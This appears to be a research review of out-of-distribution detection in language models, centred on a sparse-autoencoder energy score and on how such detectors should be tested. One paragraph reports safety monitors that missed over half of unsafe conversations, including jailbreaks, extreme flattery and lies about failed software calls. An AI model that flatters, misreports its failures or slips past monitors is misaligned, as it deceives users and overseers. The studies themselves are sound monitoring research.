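The argument implies that these methods can't be guaranteed to detect every shift, but a method can be useful even if it measures the wrong quantity. Distance detects many changes of domain almost perfectly, presumably because pretraining happens to separate domains. Someone who wants to stop a news summariser from processing recipes can test whether a method detects recipes, and doesn't need it to detect everything unfamiliar.

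Whether flagging an input is a mistake also depends on the purpose of detection. If detection is reserved for new categories, as *ClusterMine* (2025) also recommends for images, flagging a misspelt question is an error. But a developer who wants to send damaged text to a spelling checker needs that question flagged. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a model should handle a shift or flag it. Training an image classifier to be unsure about unusual inputs lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on images that had changed in appearance but still belonged to a known category.

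In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out certain kinds of misconduct. They then tested the models on seven such kinds, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about failed software calls. Adding distance and perplexity detectors raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

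More than half of the unsafe conversations still went undetected. The threshold controlled false alarms only on ordinary safe conversations, so Feng and colleagues included harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which a detector of unfamiliar text may wrongly flag. They suggest adding such cases to the training data to make them familiar. Developers would then have to find out which harmless shifts their users produce.

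## How far does one 2026 study's evidence from typos reach?

In *At the Edge of Understanding* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Suresh and colleagues showed that a score based on a model's internal activity separates clean stories from heavily misspelt ones almost perfectly. They describe the method as applicable to "a wide spectrum" of out-of-distribution inputs. The average score is also higher for verse than for clean stories, but they didn't report how reliably it separates the two, and they didn't test a change of format on its own. Few studies of typos try the same score on anything else, so this one is a good test of how far evidence from typos generalises.

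### What a sparse autoencoder does

Single numbers in a language model's hidden state seldom have a clear meaning. Many researchers suspect that the hidden state is a sum of directions, each standing for a concept such as "animal" or "past tense", with only a few present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the hidden state x as a list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from those features alone:

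z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz

The SAE learns W, b and D. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which switches off the features that don't apply. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt hidden state x̂. In the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, x has 4,096 numbers and z has 65,536, so there are far too many features for the model to store each one in its own number.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

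L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first is the squared difference between the hidden state and its reconstruction. The second is the total strength of the active features, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

An SAE trained on ordinary text learns a compact code for ordinary hidden states. Suresh and colleagues reasoned that unusual text should therefore require more features, produce a worse reconstruction, or both.

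### The energy score

The SAE energy score adds these two signs of unusual text:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

In the first term, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data. A token with the median error contributes 1, and one with three times that error contributes 3.

In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. A feature active on half of them has a weight of ln 1 = 0, and one active on 90% has a weight of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Rare features therefore raise the score and very common ones lower it. The table shows the calculation for two tokens, using invented strengths.

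| Part of the score | Weight | Ordinary token: strength | Ordinary token: contribution | Unusual token: strength | Unusual token: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active 1% of the time | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Feature active 50% of the time | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Feature active 90% of the time | −2.2 | 2 | −4.4 | 1 | −2.2 |
| Reconstruction error, relative to the median | – | – | 1.0 | – | 1.5 |
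| Energy | – | – | −3.4 | – | 8.5 |

The formula doesn't depend on why a feature is rare, so a feature for misspelt words and one for "thou" and "thee" would raise the score in the same way. This makes it plausible that the score works for many kinds of shift, but it also means that a high score, like high perplexity, doesn't show which kind has occurred.

The score's two terms may not be balanced. Average scores are above 500, while the reconstruction error should be about 1 for a typical token. Unless the researchers' code scales the error differently from the formula, rare features account for nearly all of the score. The paper gives AUROC only for the two terms combined, so it's unclear whether including the reconstruction error improves it.

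### Typos in a model that had never seen any

The cleanest evidence comes from a small, 25-million-parameter model that Suresh and colleagues trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple, typo-free stories written by GPT-4. Each character is its own token, so the score cannot merely reflect words splitting into unusual pieces.

A program added a typo to each chosen word by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing some capitals. The number of different features active in a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word had a typo, the number was nearly 30% higher than in the clean version.

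The table compares the energy score with entropy and Mahalanobis distance as detectors of misspelt stories.

| Score | AUROC, 20% of words misspelt | AUROC, 80% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best at both severities, with 20% and 80% of words misspelt. At 80%, the ordinary distance was nearly perfect too, and few people misspell that many words. At 20%, a clean story still got a higher energy score than a misspelt one in nearly one pair out of five. The energy score and the distance hardly correlated on these texts (−0.07), so each may detect some texts that the other misses.

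With a threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean stories, the energy score correctly classified 97.7% of clean stories and 99.8% of those with 80% typos. For stories with 20% typos, the AUROC was 0.815. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same threshold would catch only about a quarter of these stories. The best threshold depends on the type and intensity of the shift, as Suresh and colleagues note, so a developer who doesn't know in advance how damaged the text will be can't choose it.

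The signal is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a model that people use. Its average energy rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with 80% typos, and the two sets of scores overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the many typos that were probably in Llama's training data.

### A large loss on one exam and a small one on another

In the study's most striking accuracy result, Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.7 percentage points on MMLU when 5% of the words in the questions contained typos. To check whether the model had memorised MMLU, Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that appear in models' training data.

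| Model | Test | Clean | 5% of words misspelt | 75% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 66.7% | 51.0% | not stated |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-CF | 53.7% | not stated | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 82.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU-CF | 65.3% | not stated | 59.5% |

On MMLU-CF, Llama lost only 7.4 points even with 75% of the words misspelt. Accuracy fell steadily as typos increased, so the loss at 5% was at most 7.4 points, less than half the loss on MMLU. Suresh and colleagues call the MMLU-CF results "somewhat dampened" and conclude that memorisation isn't the only cause of the losses. That conclusion holds, because accuracy fell on both tests, but the difference between the tests is large enough to need an explanation.

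Memorisation could account for part of it, because a typo might interfere with recalling a memorised question more than with working out an answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *MMLU-CF* that some models, given only a question from MMLU, reproduced its answer options word for word. They built their own test by collecting questions from a wide range of websites, rewording them, shuffling the options and often replacing one with "None of the other choices". The rewording lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 1.5 points, while the replaced options lowered it by 4.7, so MMLU-CF is harder than MMLU as well as less familiar.

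MMLU-CF's greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Guessing would give 25% on either test, so Llama's clean score was 41.7 points above chance on MMLU and 28.7 points above chance on MMLU-CF. It lost 38% of that margin on MMLU with 5% typos, and 26% on MMLU-CF with 75% typos.

The decline on MMLU is also oddly uneven. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when the share of misspelt words rose from zero to 5%, and only 6.1 more when it rose from 5% to 75%. The sudden first drop could come from disrupted recall or from some other difference between the clean and misspelt runs.

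An independent experiment found a similar drop in a closely related model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used MulTypo, the program that imitates keyboard errors, and a second program that rewrites questions as beginners in English might write them, with a version for each of eight first languages. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, with the last two columns averaged over the eight languages.

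| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 70% typos | Second-language English | Second-language English and 10% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 |

Llama 3 8B lost 10.5 points to the first 10% of typos in standard English, but only about one point when the question was already in second-language English. This would be expected if rewriting the question had already disrupted the model's recall, but a fault in the clean run would produce the same pattern. Qwen2.5 7B, which had the same clean accuracy, lost less than one point in both kinds of English. In *LANTERN*, neither version of Llama 3.1 8B lost more than 10.6 points on MMLU with typing errors in half the words. The 15.7-point loss that Suresh and colleagues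 report at 5% is therefore unusually high, and no experiment has established why.

In the same table, losses from typos are a poor guide to other losses. Severe typos lowered GPT-5.2's score on MMLU by 4.9 points, while second-language English lowered it by 15.3. On a test of following instructions, severe typos lowered scores more than second-language English did in all four models. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on that test fell by 19.2 points with severe typos and 0.6 with second-language English. Some of the loss on MMLU may come from rewrites that left out information, as with the paraphrased film reviews, but a reader could not have predicted either pattern from the typo results.

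### Shakespeare and modern poetry

Suresh and colleagues tested style on the small model, using samples of Shakespeare and more modern English poems. The average energy scores all come from the sixth layer.

| Text | Average energy | Difference from training stories |
|---|---|---|
| Training stories | 527.9 | – |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 | +30.1 |
| Stories with 50% of words misspelt | 568.7 | +40.8 |
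| Shakespeare | 600.4 | +72.5 |

The order is sensible, with Shakespeare further from children's stories than modern poems are. Suresh and colleagues also plotted the distributions, and poetry overlaps with the stories more than Shakespeare does. But they report no AUROC or error rate for either, and an average doesn't show how many individual poems a detector would catch.

The accuracies at different thresholds imply that stories with 80% typos score about 3.7 standard deviations above clean ones. If energy rises in proportion to the number of typos, one standard deviation is about 18 points, and the average poem is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average story. The threshold that worked best for heavy typos would then miss at least half of the poems but catch most of the Shakespeare. These rough estimates assume bell curves for the scores and a straight-line increase in energy,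 so the true figures could differ considerably.

Even a high AUROC would not show that the score detects style, because Shakespeare's plays differ from the stories in vocabulary, subject and layout. The plays have speakers' names and short lines in place of paragraphs. The small model receives every line break and capital letter as a token, so layout alone could activate rare features. Rewriting the same stories in Shakespearean English, and separately laying them out as a play without changing a word, would show how much each difference contributes. The study includes neither version, nor any other change of format that keeps the wording the same.

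The small model also makes the style test easy. It was trained only on simple stories, so a recipe or a news report would be OOD for it too. Suresh and colleagues report no scores for verse in Llama 3.1 8B, where a high score would be harder to interpret because the SAE was trained on chats.

It is also unclear which layer to use. Suresh and colleagues found that different layers of the small model nearly always classified the same stories as OOD, but they checked this only with 80% typos, which are easy to detect. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a method that compares an image's SAE features with the average for its predicted category. They found that earlier layers worked best for artificially corrupted photographs and images of textures, while the last layer worked best for paintings and other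 renditions.

Karmacharya and colleagues also reported AUROC for each dataset, and these scores show differences that are not visible in an average. With one type of network, their method scored 0.986 on handwritten digits but 0.726 on a difficult set of unfamiliar categories. With another, it had the highest average AUROC of eight methods but ranked sixth on that difficult set.

### Speech transcripts

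Suresh and colleagues also tested a remedy on errors that occur in practice. They used Spoken-SQuAD, a set of questions about passages that a speech recogniser has transcribed. The transcripts contain wrong words, split words and phonetic misspellings, and each has a clean original.

The 2026 study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 pairs of passages so that the model's SAE features for a transcript moved closer to the average for clean passages. It then measured exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, on 5,351 other questions.

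| Model | Transcripts | Clean passages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.45% | 59.97% | 10.52 points |
| After fine-tuning | 58.33% | 67.88% | 9.55 points |

The score on transcripts rose by 8.88 points, almost to the original model's score on clean text. But the score on clean text also rose, by 7.91 points, so the gap shrank by less than one point. Most of the gain therefore had little to do with transcription errors. The model may have learned to give shorter answers, which would raise its score because exact match gives no credit for "It was built in 1889" if the reference answer is "1889". Fine-tuning on clean passages alone would have shown how much of the improvement was general, but the paper reports no such comparison.

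This experiment also doesn't test whether a method developed on typos works on transcripts, because the model was trained directly on transcripts. It doesn't test detection either, because Suresh and colleagues didn't report how well the energy score separates transcripts from clean passages.

In a further test, a detector that used only the number of additional active features was 67.8% accurate at distinguishing adversarial prompts that succeeded from those that failed.

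### The best case for a wider claim

In a summary for general readers, Suresh and colleagues claim broadly that atypical inputs cause a model to use an expanded set of unnecessary concepts. The claim is worth taking seriously because the average energy score rose for misspelt stories, modern poems and Shakespeare, even though the SAE learned only from ordinary text and nothing in the score was fitted to typos. A detector trained on examples of typos would have given much less reason to expect a rise in all three.

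The score also seems to indicate what the model has yet to learn. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on misspelt stories. Those with high energy scores reduced its final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by over 3% more than those with the lowest scores did. Selecting stories by entropy or Mahalanobis distance helped less. High-energy samples were also more useful for learning Shakespeare and poetry, although the results for poetry were less stable. The benefit was small in Llama 3.1 8B, which Suresh and colleagues tested only with typos.

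An earlier paper by the same group, *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), found that models activate more SAE features as their input becomes less structured, and that even pure noise activates features with recognisable meanings. This fits the results for typos well, since typos make text less structured. It's weaker support for a claim about style, because a change of style can make text more structured. A sonnet, for example, is more tightly structured than a children's story.

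These results make it plausible that the energy score responds to many kinds of unfamiliar text, but they don't establish how well it detects them. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they left many possible OOD contexts unexplored, and that their approach assumes an SAE that reconstructs hidden states well and keeps few features active.

### Do the features need to mean anything?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. The researchers built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the hidden states, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and almost all of those they recovered were among the most common. This could matter for the energy score,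 which gives the most weight to rare features, but the experiment didn't include the type of SAE that Suresh and colleagues used.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while forcing each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. These partly random SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, on how easily another model could describe their features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on how cleanly researchers could edit the model's output using those features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

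This criticism might not undermine the energy score, because the score doesn't require any feature to correspond to a concept. A rarely active feature can still indicate an unusual hidden state even if its direction is almost random. Suresh and colleagues made a similar argument and found nearly identical results when they retrained the SAE from three random starting points. The criticism is more damaging to their explanation that OOD text makes a model use spurious concepts. Neither study reports whether a partly random SAE detects typos just as well, and if it did, the detection results would give no support to that explanation.

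Features with a clear meaning may still fail on new data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. The best features were about 80% accurate on the dataset used to find them. Several also worked well on simple equations but did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Better features existed for some of the other datasets, but the usual search on the first dataset didn't find them. Simple classifiers trained directly on the hidden states were about 90% accurate on the original data but were also unreliable elsewhere.

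The energy score avoids one of these problems because it uses all the features instead of selecting some. It still depends on how often each feature was active in the SAE's training data, and that frequency can change with layout as well as content. Heindrich and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a mismatch in format between the data used to train a model, its SAE and a classifier could make the classifier less accurate. If layout affects the energy score in the same way, a detector could flag a familiar story just because someone had pasted it into a table.

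## What must a study test before it claims general out-of-distribution detection?

A study that claims general OOD detection must show that one detector, with one threshold set in advance, flags kinds of shift it was not tuned on and seldom flags harmless changes. A high AUROC on misspelt text does not show either of these.

### Naming the reference distribution

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) has a definite meaning only when researchers specify a reference distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. Roughly, a new distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the reference distribution has almost none. By this definition, photographs of cars are OOD relative to a collection of animal pictures.

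This is a strict standard, and misspelt text may meet it for one model but not another. If researchers name the reference data, readers can see that a result for a model trained only on typo-free stories may not apply to one trained on web text.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* includes an evaluation card, a short form on which researchers record why they ran the experiment, what kind of generalisation it tests, how the probabilities change, where the shifted data came from, and which stages of training and testing the shift falls between. The classification behind the card covers 619 experiments from 449 papers. The stage matters a great deal for a language model because a text can be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data and still be common in the pretraining data.

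### Choosing the shifts

A study should cover at least character noise, format, style and domain, because a detector can respond to one and miss the others. It should also include both natural and generated text. With generated text, researchers can change one thing at a time, but the detector may pick up patterns left by the program that made the changes. Natural text shows whether the detector works on what people write, although several things usually differ at once. The 2022 classification also describes a compromise, in which researchers split a collection of natural text by a property such as sentence length and use one part as the reference.

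*perturber* (Tran, 2026) provides a catalogue of 68 changes in 11 families, which makes the generated part of the test easier. Researchers select each change by name and set its parameters. Most of the changes follow fixed rules, so anyone who uses the same random seed gets exactly the same text. Tran points out that without such a standard, two studies that report results for "typos" may have tested different edits.

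The catalogue covers character noise, layout changes such as tabs and forced line breaks, and rewrites in a formal, casual, academic or legal register. A language model produces the rewrites, so they are not exactly repeatable. The catalogue does not cover changes of domain, so researchers have to collect those texts themselves.

### Measuring severity and checking the meaning

Testing only severe shifts overstates a detector's performance. The energy score of Suresh and colleagues, for example, was almost perfect on heavily misspelt stories but much weaker on lightly misspelt ones. A study should therefore report results at several severities, including ones that users are likely to produce.

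Changes of style and domain have no measure as simple as the share of misspelt words, but researchers can measure how far two collections differ, as Seegmiller and Preum did with MAUVE. One measure may not be enough, because it can miss a large shift of another kind. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, measures shifts in wording, quality and date separately. In its shifted set of academic papers, the average date is nearly nine years earlier, while the values for wording differ by at most 0.03.

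Researchers also need to check that a change of form has kept the meaning. Otherwise they may conclude that a detector responds to style when it is responding to different content. Tran used a language model to compare 313 pairs of texts, and it judged that all the layout changes kept the meaning but only 74% of the word-level changes did. The pairs came from six original texts, so these figures are weak evidence of how the catalogue would perform on a full benchmark.

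The judge may also have been too lenient. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". People should rate at least a sample of the rewrites, and for exam questions they should confirm that the answer is still correct.

### Separating style from layout and topic

Comparing Shakespeare's plays with children's stories mixes the effects of style and layout. A crossed design can separate them by presenting the same content in every combination of the two. The table gives invented average scores for one set of stories in four versions.

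| Style | Paragraphs | Play script | Effect of layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern English | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Shakespearean English | 110 | 150 | +40 |
| Effect of style | +10 | +20 | – |

Changing style alone adds 10 points, changing layout alone adds 30, and changing both adds 50, so 10 points appear only when both change. A researcher who compared only the modern paragraphs with the Shakespearean play might attribute all 50 points to style. The researcher should also calculate an AUROC for each altered version against the original, since averages don't show how many individual texts a detector would catch.

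If the rewriting model produced the Shakespearean versions but people wrote the modern ones, the detector might respond to other features of the model's writing rather than the Shakespearean style. The same model should therefore also paraphrase the modern stories without changing their style.

A medical note and a story can't have the same content, so topic needs a further comparison. Researchers can repeat the four versions with several subjects and check whether the effect of style appears in each. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which tests classifiers that estimate how well a language learner writes, describes a problem that can arise without this step. Exams often prescribe a topic for each level, so a classifier can predict the level from the topic instead of the quality of the writing. Testing on a collection left out of training lowers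 the score of a classifier that uses this shortcut, but doesn't stop it from learning the shortcut.

Varying layout separately is practical even in a large test. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text, puts the same texts into three layouts and finds that the new layouts mainly cause false alarms.

### Holding out whole kinds of shift

Tuning includes every choice researchers make after seeing how well a detector works, such as which layer to use, which features to keep and where to set the threshold. If they made those choices by testing on text with typos, good results on typos don't show that the detector can handle anything new.

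This mistake has been common in work on images. Zhang and colleagues report that several earlier studies chose their settings using the test images. In the first version of their own benchmark, the unfamiliar categories available for training overlapped with those in the test. Detectors could learn to recognise those categories, which turned OOD detection into ordinary classification.

Even choosing a layer can leak information about the test. *DRIFT* (2026) presents a detector of factual errors, and its main experiments use the best layer for each setting. To test transfer between datasets, the researchers fixed layer 19 in advance, because choosing a layer on the target dataset would have fitted the detector partly to the data meant to test it.

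*When to Trust a PFN* shows how such tuning can undermine a guarantee. Its monitor has a mathematical limit on false alarms, but for the main results the researchers chose a setting for each dataset using known shifted data, and they acknowledge that the limit doesn't cover those results. A setting fixed in advance gave similar average detection.

With four kinds of shift, researchers can tune on three, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each kind has been the test. They should leave out the whole kind, because tuning on swapped letters and testing on neighbouring-key errors would support only a claim about new typos. The choice of what to leave out matters because adjustments can backfire, as they did in the image experiments of Li and colleagues. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that robustness methods designed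 for one type of OOD text sometimes improved performance on another type and sometimes worsened it.

### Using one threshold and reporting every result

A developer has to choose a threshold before knowing which shift will occur. AUROC doesn't test whether one threshold works across shifts, because it compares scores only within each test set. A detector could have an AUROC of 1.0 on both stories and medical notes even if every ordinary medical note scored higher than every misspelt story.

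Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, found a large gap between AUROC and usable performance in a related task, detecting AI-written text. They trained a detector on nine domains and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been the test domain. The average AUROC was 0.934. But when they allowed false alarms on only 1% of the human texts in each domain, the detector caught an average of 58.8% of the AI-written ones, ranging from 27.4% to 86.6% across domains.

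A single threshold for all ten domains could have produced much worse results. The detectors gave 60.4% of human texts at least a 95% probability of being AI-written, so a developer who used 95% as the threshold would have wrongly flagged most of the human texts.

Some thresholds hold up on new data. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) tested a detector on an outside benchmark, using false-alarm limits chosen in advance. With a limit of 10%, the detector wrongly flagged 12.7% of human texts, but it stayed within the stricter limits.

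A study should also report the result for each shift, because an average depends on the mix of tests. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on five typo programs and 0.60 on one change of style. Its average is 0.925, which looks good only because five of the six tests were about typos. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in ordinary benchmarks. Changing how much each question counted moved scores by as much as 10% and shifted some models by as many as five places in a ranking of 14.

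### Comparing with simple methods

Without a strong baseline, researchers may credit a complicated detector with success that a simple one would have matched. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, on the same data as several specialised detectors of AI-written text, and it matched or beat most of them. With one false alarm allowed per thousand human peer reviews, RoBERTa caught all of the reviews written by GPT-4o, while the specialised method caught 63.5%. Several earlier papers had compared their detectors with a 2019 classifier that nobody had retrained for the task.

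Simple methods can also show that a test is too easy. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applied a score based on basic visual features to a benchmark meant to test whether detectors can detect new categories of object. The score worked nearly perfectly, so a detector could succeed on the benchmark by detecting only differences in how the pictures looked. In text, counting line breaks might separate plays from stories just as well. A new detector should at least have to beat perplexity, Mahalanobis distance and simple counts like this.

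Researchers also need to repeat the tests with several models and random seeds, since one draw of typos may be unusually easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods on images and found that none was best on every dataset. If a study claims that success on typos predicts success on other shifts, it needs enough models to calculate partial correlations between the results.

### Counting false alarms

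A detector with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms when few inputs are corrupted. The energy score catches 99.8% of stories with typos in 80% of the words and clears 97.7% of ordinary ones. If a service receives 10,000 inputs and 100 of them are this badly corrupted, the detector catches about 100 of those but also flags 2.3% of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, or about 228. Only about 30% of its alarms are then correct.

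Suppose the service also receives 2,000 harmless inputs in an unfamiliar style, which the model handles well. The table shows the results if the detector flags these inputs as rarely as ordinary text, 40% of the time, or 98% of the time. The last two rates are rough estimates, based on average energy scores, of how often the same threshold would flag modern poetry and Shakespeare, respectively.

| Harmless inputs in a new style | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, new style | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
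|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 0 | 100 | 30% |
| 2,000, with 2.3% flagged | 228 | 46 | 100 | 27% |
| 2,000, with 40% flagged | 228 | 800 | 100 | 9% |
| 2,000, with 98% flagged | 228 | 1,960 | 100 | 4% |

Even with a stricter threshold, most alarms could be false if the detector flags harmless text in an unfamiliar style. With the threshold set three standard deviations above the average for clean stories, the energy score correctly passed 99.8% of clean stories and flagged 88.6% of misspelt ones. If the service received no text in the unfamiliar style, it would get about 89 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so 82% of alarms would be correct. But if it also received the 2,000 harmless inputs in that style and the detector still flagged one in ten, there would be 200 more false alarms, and only 29% of alarms would be correct. Testing only clean and misspelt text would not reveal this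 problem.

In the image tests in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, methods with near-perfect scores became much less accurate when the familiar images included some with harmless changes in appearance. This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. *USAD* (2026) tests a detector of images altered to mislead a classifier. One version caught every altered batch and wrongly flagged 7.77% of batches of harmless new photographs.

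### Detecting a shift or a likely error

If the goal were to find all unfamiliar text, the 1,960 alarms about Shakespearean inputs would be correct, and the share of correct alarms would rise from 4% to 90%. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes between detecting unusual images to find new categories and detecting them to prevent classification errors. Flagging a familiar object with an altered appearance is always a mistake for the first purpose, but for the second it is a mistake only when the classifier would have identified the object correctly.

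Detecting a shift is therefore different from detecting a likely error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's average loss too far above its normal level.

*When to Trust a PFN* compared detectors on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Half of the shifts came from ordinary tables, and half from images or text that other models had converted into numbers. A detector based on the distance to the nearest reference examples flagged six of the seven harmful shifts at least 95% of the time, but it also flagged five of the seven harmless ones every time. In one of those five, which involved predicting people's incomes, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

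The paper's own monitor gave false alarms on fewer of the harmless shifts, but it still gave some. The researchers explain that no monitor of this kind can be perfect, because accuracy falls only if more inputs land where the model makes mistakes, while the monitor also responds to changes elsewhere. To claim that a detector warns of errors, a study would need to show that, within each kind of shift, the model makes mistakes more often on flagged inputs than on unflagged ones. Otherwise the detector might only be separating misspelt questions from clean ones, without showing which misspelt questions the model will get wrong.

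### Matching the claim to the evidence

A narrow study can still be useful if its claim is equally narrow. The table lists the strongest claim that good results on each kind of test would support.

| What the researchers tested | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| One typo program at one severity, on one model | It detects this typo recipe at this severity in this model |
| Several typo programs and natural typos, at several severities | It detects character noise in this range of severities |
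| Plays or poems against ordinary stories | It detects these collections, for whatever reason |
| The same content in two styles and two layouts, on several topics | It detects this change of style apart from layout and topic |
| All four kinds of shift, some of each used in tuning | It detects the kinds of shift used in tuning |
| The same, with one threshold and harmless shifts included | It detects those kinds with a known rate of false alarms |
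| Each kind left out of tuning in turn, with one threshold, harmless shifts, simple baselines, and several models and seeds | It detects shifts of types not used in tuning |

### Can any list of shifts be long enough?

Even the last claim in the table is not completely general, because text can change in unlimited ways. Suppose researchers could draw kinds of shift at random from everything users will ever produce, and a detector succeeded on all four they drew. A detector that fails on 53% of all kinds would still pass four such tests about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that their detector fails on no more than 53% of kinds. After 30 successes, the limit would be about 10%. In practice nobody can draw shifts at random, so even these limits are too optimistic.

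The objection rules out an unlimited claim, but no study could support one anyway because, as Yu and colleagues argue, any claim about performance under shift has to assume something about the type and degree of the shift. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) make such an assumption explicit in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They divide a shift into a part researchers can observe and a part they can't, then calculate how badly a model might perform for a given strength of the unobserved part. Their method concerns a model's performance, but studies of detection could state their assumptions in a similar way.

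A short list of test shifts can disprove a broad claim, even though it can't prove one. A detector that misses a single held-out style that users commonly write in is not general, however well it handles typos.

The workload is easier to deal with. Testing four kinds of shift at three severities, with three models and five seeds, makes 180 combinations. But many detectors need only one pass through the model for each text, with no answer to generate, and a typical rule-based change in Tran's catalogue takes about 24 microseconds. Most of the work is in rewriting texts in new styles, checking their meaning and collecting texts from new domains.

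Researchers could start with 500 texts, each in the four crossed versions, for 2,000 texts in all. This would estimate each detection rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. If they lack the resources for that, they can test only typos and limit their claim to detecting typos.
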